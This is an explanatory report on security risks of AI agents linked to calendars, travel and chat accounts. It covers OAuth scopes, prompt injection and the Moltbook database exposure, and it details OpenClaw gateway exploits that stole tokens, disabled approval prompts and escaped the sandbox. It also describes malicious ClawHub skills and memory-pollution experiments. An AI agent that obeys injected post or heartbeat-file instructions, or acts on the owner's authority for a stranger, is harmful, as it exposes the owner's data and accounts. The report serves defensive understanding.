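# Security risks of AI agents connected to calendars, bookings and messaging through a shared platform

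## How agents are connected to calendars, bookings and messages

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions, such as sending a message, changing a booking or moving a meeting. People and companies give an agent access to their existing accounts, such as a calendar, an airline account or a chat workspace. These accounts are the agent's linked services. Many agents depend on an agent platform, a service that runs agents for many users at once, stores the credentials for their accounts, or supplies the agents with instructions.

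AI agents are useful because they can access things like calendars, bookings and messages, and anyone who takes control of an agent gets the same access. When many agents depend on one platform, a flaw in that platform can give an attacker control of all of them at once. The owners may not notice, because agents are meant to work unsupervised. In 2025 and 2026, researchers demonstrated several attacks of this kind, and criminals carried out others against companies.

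### What the agents do for their owners

OpenAI introduced its personal agents, called Dots, on 29 September 2026. Each Dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, so it keeps working after its owner closes the app, and it can connect to more than 4,000 other apps, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). The owner can message it in ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. At first a personal Dot required a subscription of at least $100 a month. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to its $20-a-month plan, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026). For companies on the Enterprise plan, Dots were off by default in September, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), but are now on by default, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

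The agents do everyday jobs. OpenAI's examples are catching a rise in an internet bill and rearranging shifts at a volunteer event to resolve a scheduling conflict. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* also lists scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements.

Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, had launched a rival agent called Muse three weeks earlier. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, Muse reads its owner's email, books travel, fills in forms, negotiates and pays by card. It has a free tier. Meta at first offered it only to adults in the United States, through a dedicated app and WhatsApp, as Communicate Online reported in *Meta launches Muse AI agent to send emails, book trips and shop*.

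Workplace agents do similar work on a company's accounts. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer office jobs, can refresh a meeting agenda from new Slack updates or revise a presentation when feedback arrives by email, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a traveller is booked on an early flight on Thursday, and a client moves that day's meeting to the late afternoon. The traveller writes to her agent, "Move my flight and tell the team." The agent can do this only because she connected her accounts weeks before.

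According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, a user connects a Google calendar by picking it from a list in ChatGPT's settings, signing in to the right account, and reviewing and approving the permissions on Google's authorization screen. Google then issues an access token, a digital key that lets software use the account without the password. Whoever holds an access token can usually use it until it expires or someone revokes it. Google's access tokens last about an hour, so a platform that works through the night also stores a refresh token, a longer-lived key that it uses to get new access tokens. The software link that uses these keys to reach the calendar is called a connector.

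Each token has a scope, the list of actions it permits. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope they need, and it offers one that only lets an app view calendar events. ChatGPT requests a broader one, calendar.events, according to OpenAI's *在 ChatGPT 中使用 Google 應用程式*, the Chinese edition of a help page on Google apps. Google's *Class CalendarService.ScopeConstants* defines this scope as "View and edit events on all your calendars". An agent that only needs to read one day's events therefore has permission to edit every event on the user's calendars. For Gmail, ChatGPT requests gmail.modify, which permits reading, writing and sending mail.

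She also cannot shorten the list of permissions. She can connect fewer Google apps, but OpenAI requires her to approve every permission it requests for each app she connects. Developers of general-purpose agents request broad access because they do not know what an owner will want next week, and an agent with view-only access could not move a meeting. The drawback is that the token allows everything the agent might ever need to do.

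In a company, an administrator rather than the employee may decide what an agent can access. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* explains that some Outlook actions need permissions that an administrator must grant for the whole organisation. For company-managed Google accounts, Google also checks whether the organisation trusts the ChatGPT app or has approved it for the requested scopes, according to OpenAI.

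If the airline has no connector, the agent can open the airline's website in a browser and log in as the traveller would. With the owner's permission, a Dot can fill in logins saved in the password manager 1Password or in ChatGPT's own, Keverenge reported. Such a login usually has no scope, so the agent can do whatever the traveller can do on the site. Some booking services object to this practice. Resy, which handles restaurant reservations, has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

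When the traveller's message arrives, the platform combines it with the company's standing instructions to the model, whatever the agent has saved about her, and a description of each tool. The model reads all of this text and, to look up Thursday's events, writes a short structured request that names the calendar tool and the date. Ordinary software on the platform picks up the request, the connector attaches the stored token, and Google checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the action. Google cannot check whether the traveller wanted the action. The platform then adds the day's events, as text, to what the model has read so far.

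The model works out from those events that a midday flight would still arrive in time. It calls the booking tool to find a seat and change the reservation, pausing for the traveller's approval if there is a fare difference to pay. Then it calls the chat tool to post the new arrival time in the team's Slack channel.

In a carefully built platform, the model never sees the token because the connector attaches it afterwards. Meta says Muse similarly cannot directly access passwords or payment information, according to ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop*. If the model never sees the token, someone who gains control of the model can use the traveller's access while that control lasts, but cannot necessarily steal the token.

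Approval settings are different from scopes, though the two are easy to confuse. Users can set ChatGPT to always ask before using an app, or let it read, take low-risk actions or, for some apps, do everything without asking. As OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains, this setting only changes when ChatGPT asks before using access the app already has. If a traveller picks the most cautious setting, the platform still holds a token that can edit all her calendars.

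While her request runs, the platform is also running requests for many other people. Tenant isolation is meant to stop one customer or agent on a platform from reaching another's data or code. Both companies provide it partly by using separate machines. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) states that each Dot has its own computer. Muse keeps its owner's data and credentials on what Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called "an isolated linux computer" in a statement quoted by Communicate Online.

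### Why text can take over an agent

The model read the descriptions of Thursday's events, some of which the traveller did not write. Suppose a stranger sent one of the events and added a sentence below the agenda telling AI assistants to send the week's appointments to an outside address. This is prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

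The attack can work because a language model receives the company's rules, the traveller's request and the stranger's sentence as a single sequence of text. Developers put markers around the different parts and train models to give the owner's words priority over text from a web page or an email. This makes an attack less likely to succeed, but a trained model does not always follow that priority, and an attacker can keep rewording the text until a version works.

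Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which a visitor typed a database command into a web form and the database ran it. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022 after this similarity. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database never runs the data. Language models have no equally firm boundary between commands and data. Having the model disregard all outside text would not solve the problem either, because the traveller wants her agent to act on some of it, such as the client's note that the meeting has moved.

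The user does not have to be present when hostile text arrives. Some ChatGPT users can set up tasks that start automatically when a new message arrives in Gmail or a Slack channel. OpenAI writes that such a task stays within the permissions its owner has already given and pauses if an action needs approval. Even so, the sender of an email can influence when the agent runs as well as what it reads.

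In 2025 Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that puts private information at risk: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents data theft, although an agent with no way to send data out can still be fooled. The traveller's request needs all three because her calendar is private, other people can write in it, and telling the team means sending a message. Allowing the agent to post only in one Slack channel would help, but if it can also open web pages, it may leak data in the address of a page it visits.

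Each additional account connected to an agent makes it more likely that hostile content and private data will end up in the same conversation. Notebookcheck reported that ChatGPT has accepted several Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts accounts in one conversation since 28 August 2026. A hostile email sent to someone's personal address can therefore appear alongside their work calendar.

The trifecta is a rule about data theft and covers little other damage. An agent that can cancel flights can do harm after reading a malicious calendar event, even if it has no access to private data and no way to send data out.

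### Impersonation, hijacking and stolen tokens

An attacker may also gain access without prompt injection, by finding a database that the platform left open, a login check that accepts the wrong person, or a store of keys. Reports of an agent "takeover" often leave unclear what the attacker gained, which varies a good deal.

In account impersonation, the attacker acts under an agent's name on the platform, without necessarily controlling the agent. In agent hijacking, the attacker decides what the agent does with its tools and permissions. In token theft, the attacker takes the access tokens and uses the linked services directly, without going through the agent. The consequences for the traveller would be roughly as follows.

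| Kind of control | Her calendar | Her flight | Her messages | What she would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account impersonation | No direct access | No direct access | The attacker can post on the platform as her agent, for example giving colleagues a false arrival time | Posts she never asked for, if she checks the agent's account; nothing odd in her calendar or airline account |
| Agent hijacking | The attacker can read and edit whatever the scope covers | The attacker can change or cancel the booking, unless the platform stops for her approval | The attacker can write to anyone the agent can write to | Altered events, an email from the airline, and entries in the agent's history that may pass for ordinary work |
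| Token theft | The attacker can read and edit events from another computer until the token expires or someone revokes it | Safe, unless the thief also has an airline token or login | The attacker can read and send whatever the messaging token's scope allows | Nothing in the agent's history; possibly altered events, or an unfamiliar location in the service's access records |

An attacker may be able to use one kind of control to gain another. An impersonator's post may contain an injected instruction that hijacks the agents that read it. A hijacked agent may then be able to find tokens if the platform keeps them on the machine where the agent works.

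Hijacked agents and stolen tokens need different defences. An approval prompt can stop a hijacked agent from cancelling the flight, but it doesn't stop a thief with a stolen token, because the prompt comes from the platform and the thief can use the token directly with Google. The thief's access is limited by the token's scope, its expiry time and how soon someone revokes it, but the thief keeps any calendar already copied.

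The owner can also see some attacks more easily than others. According to Keverenge, a Dot's profile lists what it is working on, what it is monitoring and what it has finished, so a traveller who reads the list has some chance of spotting a hijacked agent. The list would show no sign of a stolen token. Google's records might, but they would tend to attribute the visits to ChatGPT, the app the traveller approved.

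### Why a shared platform changes the scale

An attacker who wanted a thousand people's calendars used to have to either deceive each person or break into the calendar service, for the most part. Attacking a platform that holds tokens for all of them is another option, and possibly an easier one. Google's defences are of limited use here because the requests arrive with valid tokens. One platform's tokens may also give access to accounts at many otherwise unrelated companies.

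Agents share instructions as well as keys. These instructions come from common sources, including the platform's standing text and skills, which are add-ons containing instructions, and sometimes code, for a new task. An attacker who can alter such a source can influence every agent that loads it without stealing anything first. Ordinary features also spread instructions. According to OpenAI, a ChatGPT user can share an event-triggered task, and each eligible recipient then schedules a copy that runs on the recipient's own connected accounts.

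A hostile calendar event affects only the agents that read it, and running agents on separate machines should confine the damage when one goes wrong. But a shared system still has to create those machines, update them and connect them to the outside. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls the agent "secure, private", and company policy bars Meta from accessing users' Muse data. But Meta acknowledges that it could technically access the machines, as WIRED reported and TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* repeated. Meta planned to release a more locked-down version later in 2026. Until it does, an intruder with enough internal access at Meta might be able to reach the machines the same way.

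The agents also share suppliers. Since late October, some American subscribers have been able to text their Dots, and those texts pass through an outside company called Linq. OpenAI says it has tested this arrangement extensively for ways to break in, using its own models and outside security firms. The traveller has probably never heard of Linq and has no way to judge the test results.

One advantage of a shared platform over agents that people run on their own computers is that the operator can fix a fault once for everybody and cancel every token it holds the same afternoon. People who maintain their own agents have to learn of the fault, then find and install the update, and some never will. The central fix helps less if an attacker finds the fault before the operator does.

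## Moltbook: an open database with the keys of every agent

Moltbook is a Reddit-style discussion forum where AI agents write the posts and people are only supposed to read them. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he had wanted an agent that did more than answer his emails, so he and the agent built a site for agents to use when they had no tasks. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days.

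Most of the agents on Moltbook used OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers and connect to their files and messaging apps. According to Okta's *Agents run amok*, an OpenClaw agent can answer emails, browse the web and check its owner in for a flight. Moltbook gave these agents a place to meet and instructions for using it. It did not run them or store the keys to their owners' email and airline accounts.

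### How an agent joined

To register an agent, its owner only had to send it a link to a skill, a file of instructions on Moltbook's website, and ask it to follow them. Willison (2026) explains in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that the skill had the agent save copies of several instruction files and then register through the site's API, the interface that software uses in place of web pages.

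According to Moltbook's instructions, an agent received a secret API key when it registered and had to include the key in every later request. It also received a claim link and a verification code for its owner, who was meant to post the code on X to prove ownership. Only about 16,000 of some 1.5 million accounts had a verified owner, the security researcher Jameson O'Reilly said in Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*.

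An agent's API key was an access token that worked only on Moltbook, so Google or an airline would have rejected it. Anyone who held the key could post, comment and vote as that agent.

The instructions also had the agent add Moltbook to its heartbeat, an OpenClaw feature that wakes the agent on a schedule to work through a list of tasks without a message from its owner. From then on, the agent would fetch a file called heartbeat.md from Moltbook's website every four hours or more and follow the instructions in it.

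### A public key without the rules behind it

Moltbook kept its data in Supabase, a commercial database service. A web page needs a way to request data such as the latest posts, so Supabase gives developers a key that they can safely publish in the page's code. This key only identifies the project. Separate rules, called row-level security, determine which rows of each table a visitor can read or change. On a site like Moltbook, a sensible rule would release an agent's secret key only to that agent's owner. A stranger who used the public key to request every agent's secret key would then get an empty list.

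Moltbook had no such rules. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found the public key within minutes, in code that the site sent to every visitor's browser, according to the company's *Hacking Moltbook*. When they requested a few agents' records from the database, it returned the agents' names and secret keys without requiring a login. O'Reilly, who found the same fault separately, said that two database statements would have protected the keys.

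Schlicht had said publicly that he did not write any of Moltbook's code and that AI had built it from his design. Wiz researcher Gal Nagli said in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) that Wiz had found the same exposure in many other applications built this way. AI may make the mistake more common, but O'Reilly, speaking about similar flaws in OpenClaw, said that even experienced developers have always overlooked such things.

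### What Wiz could read and change

The database held API keys for about 1.5 million agents but listed about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. The site did not limit how many agents one person could register. Nagli told Fortune that he had directed his agent to register a million accounts. If those accounts were already in the database when Wiz counted, they made up about two-thirds of the total.

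Wiz also found about 35,000 email addresses, most of them from a waiting list for a planned Moltbook product for developers. Another table held 4,060 unencrypted private conversations between agents. In some, agents had shared OpenAI API keys, which give access to a different company's service.

The researchers could write to the database as well as read it. They confirmed this by replacing the text of an existing post with a short note identifying it as a security test. Wiz considers write access much more dangerous than a data leak, because thousands of agents read the posts and some might act on them.

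Wiz worked through the repairs with Moltbook over one evening. Its published timeline runs as follows.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook's maintainer in a direct message on X |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports the missing rules and the exposed agent keys |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
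| 00:31 | Wiz discovers that anyone can still change posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks changes to posts |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, including the waiting list |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures the remaining tables |

The repair was finished less than three hours after Wiz's report. For 75 minutes after the first fix, strangers could still change the content that agents read, although they could no longer see the agents' keys. Securing the tables also did not cancel any keys that someone might already have copied.

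### O'Reilly's separate discovery

404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* describes how O'Reilly reached the database by another path. He had already found security flaws in OpenClaw and had tricked Grok, xAI's chatbot, into signing up for a Moltbook account. He told Schlicht about that weakness and offered to help. By O'Reilly's account, Schlicht answered that he would give everything to AI, so O'Reilly sent instructions for the AI.

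A day passed without another reply, during which O'Reilly came across the open database. He showed it to 404 Media, whose reporters saw the list of agents' keys and, with his permission, used the fault to update his Moltbook account. Wiz credits him with finding the misconfiguration independently. Two parties found it within days of the launch using little more than a web browser, so others could have found it too.

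### Whether the keys gave control of the agents

404 Media's report describes taking over an agent's account and posting whatever one likes. Wiz similarly writes of "complete account impersonation", although it also says that an attacker could have hijacked every account. The headline of 404 Media's report made a broader claim, that the database let anyone take control of any agent on the site, and O'Reilly used the phrase "full control".

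An OpenClaw agent ran on its owner's computer and contacted Moltbook from there. A thief with the agent's Moltbook key could send requests to Moltbook in its name, but could not use the key to connect to the owner's computer. The real agent would have kept working for its owner. Its access to email, calendars and chat apps depended on other keys, which were not in any of the tables that Wiz describes.

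Impersonating the traveller's agent on Moltbook would have let a thief read the agent's private conversations there, but not reach her calendar, flight or Slack messages.

Impersonation can still do harm. O'Reilly gave the example of Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI with 1.9 million followers on X, whose agent's key was in the database. Someone could have used that agent to promote a cryptocurrency scam, and many readers would have assumed that Karpathy approved. An attacker could also have taken over accounts for longer, because the database contained the claim links and verification codes. O'Reilly told Gizmodo that an attacker could have claimed any of about 1.47 million unverified accounts before its owner did. Most of those accounts probably mattered to nobody, because one person could easily create a million of them.

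The OpenAI keys in the private conversations are an exception, because anyone who copied one could have used OpenAI's models at the owner's expense until the owner cancelled it. That is token theft in the full sense. Wiz does not say how many of these keys there were. According to the security company Tenable, messaging was one of the few Moltbook functions that needed a human's approval, so the owners had some reason to think the conversations were private.

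An attacker could have reached a calendar or an inbox only by getting instructions to the agent itself. Moltbook offered two ways to do that.

### Through the posts that agents read

Agents visiting Moltbook read posts as text, which left them open to prompt injection. An attacker who could edit the database could have added instructions to a popular post, or to one by an agent that others followed. O'Reilly described a subtler version to Gizmodo, in which the attacker uses a stolen key to plant instructions in an agent's own post history and the agent later reads them as its own writing. He imagined someone doing this to hundreds of thousands of agents at once.

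Wiz demonstrated the first half of such an attack by changing a live post, but did not test whether any agent would follow instructions in an altered post. O'Reilly's version remained hypothetical.

Some weeks later, researchers at the security company Zenity tested the second half without using the database flaw, as they describe in Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*. They opened several accounts and published posts linking to a harmless page that recorded its visitors. Before posting, they tested drafts on their own agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and two Claude models, by inserting each draft into a saved copy of Moltbook's feed. The agents mostly ignored simple prompt injections and skipped or voted down posts that pushed too hard. Posts that told a story or discussed how agents are set up worked much better.

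On the live site, the page received visits from more than 1,000 different internet addresses in over 70 countries in less than a week. This shows that strangers could use ordinary posts to get many people's agents to open a link. But opening a link is a normal part of browsing, and an agent that does it might still refuse to send its owner's calendar to a stranger. Zenity points out that a malicious poster could have included far more harmful instructions, but it did not test whether the agents would have followed them.

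However, Zenity worked under limits that an intruder with access to the database would not have faced. Moltbook restricted how often a new account could post and suspended accounts that repeated themselves. Spam pushed each new post out of view within about ten minutes. But some posts had stayed on the site's "Hot" list for more than 17 days, and agents fetched them again at every visit. If the list already worked that way in January, an intruder could have reached many more agents by editing one of those posts.

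An altered post might also influence an agent without giving it any instructions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a private copy of Moltbook for *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* and filled it with believable false information about software security, finance and academic references. OpenClaw agents read the posts during their heartbeats, and the researchers then gave the agents related tasks.

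The false information misled the agents in up to 61% of cases within the same session. Agents also saved it to their long-term memory at rates of up to 91%, and it affected up to 76% of their answers in later sessions. These are the highest rates from a controlled experiment on bad advice, not stolen data. Still, Zhang and colleagues found that some of the effect survived when they mixed the false posts with ordinary ones, as on a real site.

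### Through the heartbeat file

On 30 January, a day before Wiz reported the open database, Willison quoted the heartbeat instructions and warned that people had "better hope" that the site's owner never "rug pulls or has their site compromised". In a rug pull, the person running a project wins people's trust and then cheats them.

Every agent fetched the same file, heartbeat.md, so anyone able to replace it could have given them all new instructions. Agents checked the file about every four hours, so most would have had the new version by the end of the day. By the time of Zenity's experiment, Moltbook was encouraging agents to check every 30 minutes, so a malicious version would have spread faster.

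The agents would also have had more reason to follow this file than an ordinary post. A well-trained model treats a post as a stranger's words, but the task list on the owner's computer contained an instruction to fetch the heartbeat file and follow it, so whatever the file contained would have appeared to have the owner's approval. The genuine version contained mild suggestions, such as checking for messages and browsing when curious. A malicious version could have contained instructions to search the owner's email or forward the week's appointments. Some models would probably have refused, but any agent that complied would have been hijacked, giving the attacker access to all the services its owner had linked.

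Agents did follow the schedule in the heartbeat instructions, but no researcher demonstrated an attack by replacing the file. It is not clear that the database flaw would have let anyone replace it, because Wiz changed a post in the database, whereas agents fetched heartbeat.md from the website. The exposed tables included one for site administrators, which might have helped an intruder get further, but Wiz does not report trying. The people who ran Moltbook could have changed the file at any time without exploiting a flaw.

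An attacker using either method would have reached far fewer than 1.5 million agents. Li estimated how many accounts were running on their own by measuring how regularly they posted, since an agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, about 1,500 posted regularly enough to look autonomous. More than half posted so irregularly that people were probably prompting them. After its own experiment, Zenity put the number of active agents in the hundreds rather than the tens of thousands. Both estimates miss some agents, because an agent can read Moltbook without posting or opening links. Even so, the real number is probably in the thousands.

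### What owners could have noticed

An owner could have spotted a forged post by checking the agent's public profile, but the profile would not have shown that someone had copied the agent's key or read its private conversations.

A hijacked agent would have been harder to catch, because people do not usually see what happens during a heartbeat. Zhang and colleagues explain that, by default, OpenClaw's chat window shows neither the posts an agent reads in the background nor the tools it uses. If the agent decides that nothing needs its owner's attention, the software discards its reply. The session's transcript may hold a record, but few people would think to read it. Most owners could have detected the hijacking only from its consequences, such as an email in the sent folder they hadn't requested.

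The repair was much easier to notice. According to Li, the site went offline for about 44 hours and returned on 3 February with every agent's key reset, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. About three-quarters of the agents that had been posting on a regular schedule never reappeared in Li's data. Many of their owners had presumably lost interest, and some may not have noticed that their agents had stopped. Li's account contradicts O'Reilly, who told Gizmodo he assumed that Moltbook had not replaced the exposed keys, because doing so would lock out every agent and Schlicht might have no way to send out new ones.

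Neither Wiz nor 404 Media reported any sign that criminals had used the open database, but this is only weak reassurance because neither published a review of its access records. 404 Media also pointed out that anyone who knew of the fault could have posted as any agent, so nobody can be sure which early posts were genuine. The site was only four days old when Moltbook finished the repair, which at least limited the time for abuse.

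People abused Moltbook through ordinary posts. The security company Permiso found agents urging others to delete their accounts or join cryptocurrency schemes, according to SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network*. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that a search of public posts and comments found 5,105 matches for phrases used to manipulate agents, although some may come from agents discussing such attacks. The search also found 572 apparent API keys, posted by 101 agents, so some agents were leaking keys independently of the database flaw.

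### Meta buys the site

Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). This was six months before it launched its own agent, Muse. Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, joined Meta's AI research unit, and Meta praised their way of connecting agents through an "always-on directory", according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. The purchase also let Meta change the heartbeat file. By June, Moltbook listed nearly 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them with a verified owner.

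Within days of the sale, Moltbook changed its terms of service to make users fully responsible for what their agents do, Digital Today reported. An owner might therefore be responsible even if the agent acted on a post that an intruder had altered.

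## OpenClaw: one control program for every linked account

Someone with a stolen Moltbook key could not open the agents' linked accounts, because the keys to those accounts were on the owners' computers. OpenClaw used those keys on the owners' behalf, so an attacker who took over an owner's OpenClaw could reach every account that owner had connected.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot, which let people control a Mac by sending it WhatsApp messages. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early March 2026 OpenClaw had more stars than any other software project on GitHub, the site where developers share code. Stars work like bookmarks, so they are a better measure of interest than of use.

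### The gateway and the accounts behind it

OpenClaw is self-hosted, meaning it runs on a computer its owner controls, such as a laptop or rented server. Everything passes through one program, the gateway, which runs continuously in the background. According to Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), the gateway checks who is connecting, stores the settings and chat sessions, and directs the agent. Phones and other computers can connect to the gateway as nodes, and it can then have them run commands, use the camera or read the contacts.

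If the traveller used OpenClaw, she could send "Move my flight and tell the team" from WhatsApp. The gateway would pass her message to a model, often one that Anthropic or OpenAI runs. It would then carry out the model's requests to read her calendar, change her booking and post in Slack. The gateway could also open her files and run commands on her computer as if she had typed them.

OpenClaw needs the user's credentials to control her linked accounts. It stored WhatsApp credentials, Telegram and Discord tokens, and keys for AI models as unencrypted text in one folder, according to Adversa AI's *OpenClaw security 101* (2026). Any program that could read the folder could copy them.

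By default, OpenClaw asked its owner before running a dangerous command. The owner could also make it run commands in a sandbox, which limited their access to the rest of the computer. The gateway required a password or a long random token and normally accepted connections only from the computer it ran on. Its designers assumed that anything connecting from that computer was the owner's own software.

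OpenClaw treats every command from the model as the owner's wish, according to *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* by the AI security company Irregular. Irregular argues that the program has no layer for telling the owner's requests apart from instructions the model picked up elsewhere. The company calls the result a "hijacked deputy", an agent that uses its owner's authority on someone else's behalf.

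### A link that gave away the gateway

A single visit to a malicious web page was once enough to take over an owner's agent and computer, according to depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026). The number in the title identifies the flaw in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws. Li and colleagues give the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10.

The attack began with the dashboard, a web page where the owner controls the agent. A link to the dashboard could include a gateway address. The dashboard would save that address and immediately connect to it, sending the owner's gateway token. An attacker could put their own server's address in a link and receive the token when the owner opened it or visited a page that opened it in the background.

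The attacker could now log in directly if the owner had put the gateway on the open internet. Most people had not, but the security company depthfirst found a way to reach the gateway through the owner's browser. Browsers normally stop a page on one site from freely exchanging data with another, but they don't apply this rule to WebSockets, which are connections that stay open in both directions. A program that accepts WebSockets has to check which site each connection comes from, and the gateway didn't. A script on the attacker's page could therefore connect to the gateway from inside the owner's browser and present the stolen token. This worked even if the gateway accepted only local connections, as an advisory in GitLab's database notes.

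The token carried administrator rights, including the right to change the protections. In the demonstration, the script turned off the approval prompts, moved commands out of the sandbox and ran a harmless test command on the computer. This took milliseconds, and the victim did not have to type or approve anything. MITRE (2026), an American research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, called the outcome "a full host compromise".

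An attacker in this position could hijack the agent to read the traveller's messages and edit her calendar. They could also run commands on her computer to copy the folder of credentials, then use the stolen tokens to access her accounts even after she had shut OpenClaw down. The approval prompt would not have protected her flight, because this attacker could turn the prompt off. She might have noticed later that the prompts had stopped appearing.

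OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw by making the dashboard require the user's confirmation before it connects to a new gateway. Versions up to 2026.1.24-1 remain vulnerable. The company also advised owners to replace any token that might have leaked. It reported no criminal use, although another person had independently found the same bug.

### The flaw that Oasis Security named ClawJacked

Li and colleagues mistakenly call CVE-2026-25253 "ClawJacked". The Hacker News (2026) reported that Oasis Security, another security company, gave that name to a different flaw, which it published on 26 February. OSV lists that flaw separately as *CVE-2026-32025* (2026).

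Both attacks began with a web page and ended with control of the gateway, but in the Oasis attack the attacker guessed the gateway's password instead of stealing a token. The gateway limited wrong guesses from other computers, but it neither limited nor recorded wrong guesses from the computer it ran on. A script running in the owner's browser counted as local, and in Oasis Security's tests it made hundreds of guesses a second. At that speed it could try a list of common passwords in under a second and a large dictionary in minutes. After a correct guess, the gateway accepted the script as a trusted device without asking the owner.

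Oasis Security carried out the whole attack from an unrelated website and exchanged messages with the agent, while the user saw nothing unusual. It did not steal from a test user's accounts, but it pointed out that an attacker could have told the agent to search Slack for keys, read private messages or copy files from connected devices.

In the advisory listed as GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026), OpenClaw's developers called the flaw "serious, but conditional" because the attacker had to guess the password. An owner who used a long random token was practically safe. The developers released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours of the report.

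The mix-up over the name could mislead owners about which update they need. Every version before 2026.2.25 had the password flaw, including those with the fix for the stolen token. An owner who updated in early February and chose a weak password could therefore still have lost control of the agent to a web page later that month.

### From a WhatsApp message to the computer

An attacker could also start by sending the agent a message. In July 2026 The Hacker News reported that a researcher had combined three flaws, all already fixed, into an attack that began with a WhatsApp message and ended with code running on the host computer, outside the sandbox. Secure Blink, a security company, describes what each flaw contributed.

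As in any prompt injection, the agent had to read the message and act on it. The message led it to run a command with environment variables that the attacker had chosen. These are settings that a program passes to other programs it starts. Some can change what a program does, so OpenClaw had a filter for dangerous ones, but the attacker's settings got through it.

The command used Git, a common tool for downloading and tracking code. Git has a feature that lets a download address name a program to run in place of an ordinary network connection. With this feature available, fetching code could run the attacker's program. The last flaw was in the sandbox, which was supposed to limit the folders a command could reach. The attacker got around those limits and reached the host, where they could steal credentials and run more code.

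VulnCheck's advisory *OpenClaw < 2026.6.6 Authentication Bypass via Git ext transport* seems to cover the Git step, and it credits Chinmohan Nayak with the discovery. The flaw can be exploited only where an owner has enabled the affected feature and an attacker can reach it, a condition also given in NVD's official record, *CVE-2026-62200*. The agent must also accept messages from the attacker, and the model must follow the attacker's instructions. Secure Blink does not say how often the model did so. These conditions make the attack less reliable than the one through the dashboard, which did not depend on the model's response.

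A rule about who may give the agent orders helps only if the software applies it correctly. Version 2026.6.6 also fixed a flaw that let a WhatsApp group's ID pass a check meant for senders with extra rights, according to NixOS, a software project that tracks such flaws. The sandbox had already failed in the spring, when the security company Cyera combined four other flaws to steal data and keep control of the host, according to The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors*. The developers fixed those four flaws in version 2026.4.22.

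### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Researchers demonstrated the attacks on the gateway and the sandbox, but criminals used ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace of skills for its agents. Early in 2026 the project did not require anyone to review a skill's code before publication, according to Li and colleagues.

Koi Security, a company that checks software add-ons, examined 2,857 skills on the ClawHub marketplace and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. Adversa AI reported that most belonged to a campaign Koi named ClawHavoc, which spread Atomic Stealer, a program that steals information from Macs. The count rose to 1,184 as the investigation widened beyond the original 2,857 skills, so dividing the new count by 2,857 would overstate the malicious share. Neither count measures how many people installed the skills.

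A skill can do so much damage because OpenClaw runs it with the agent's own access. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) takes apart several examples. Three of them combined a useful-looking function with a hidden one:

| What the skill offered | What it also did | What could outlast the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Odds from a prediction market | Gave an outsider a live command line on the computer as soon as the agent loaded the script, even just to read its help text | The connection, until someone stops it |
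| The weather in London | Tried to add an outsider's login key to the computer's list of permitted keys | The login key |
| Weather data | Sent the file in which owners usually keep their secret keys to an outside address | The stolen keys, until the owner cancels them |

The owner of an agent with either weather skill would have seen a normal forecast. The second skill also hid the error message that would have appeared if its attempt failed. VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, describes that skill as a proof of concept. The login key would have worked only on a computer that accepted remote logins.

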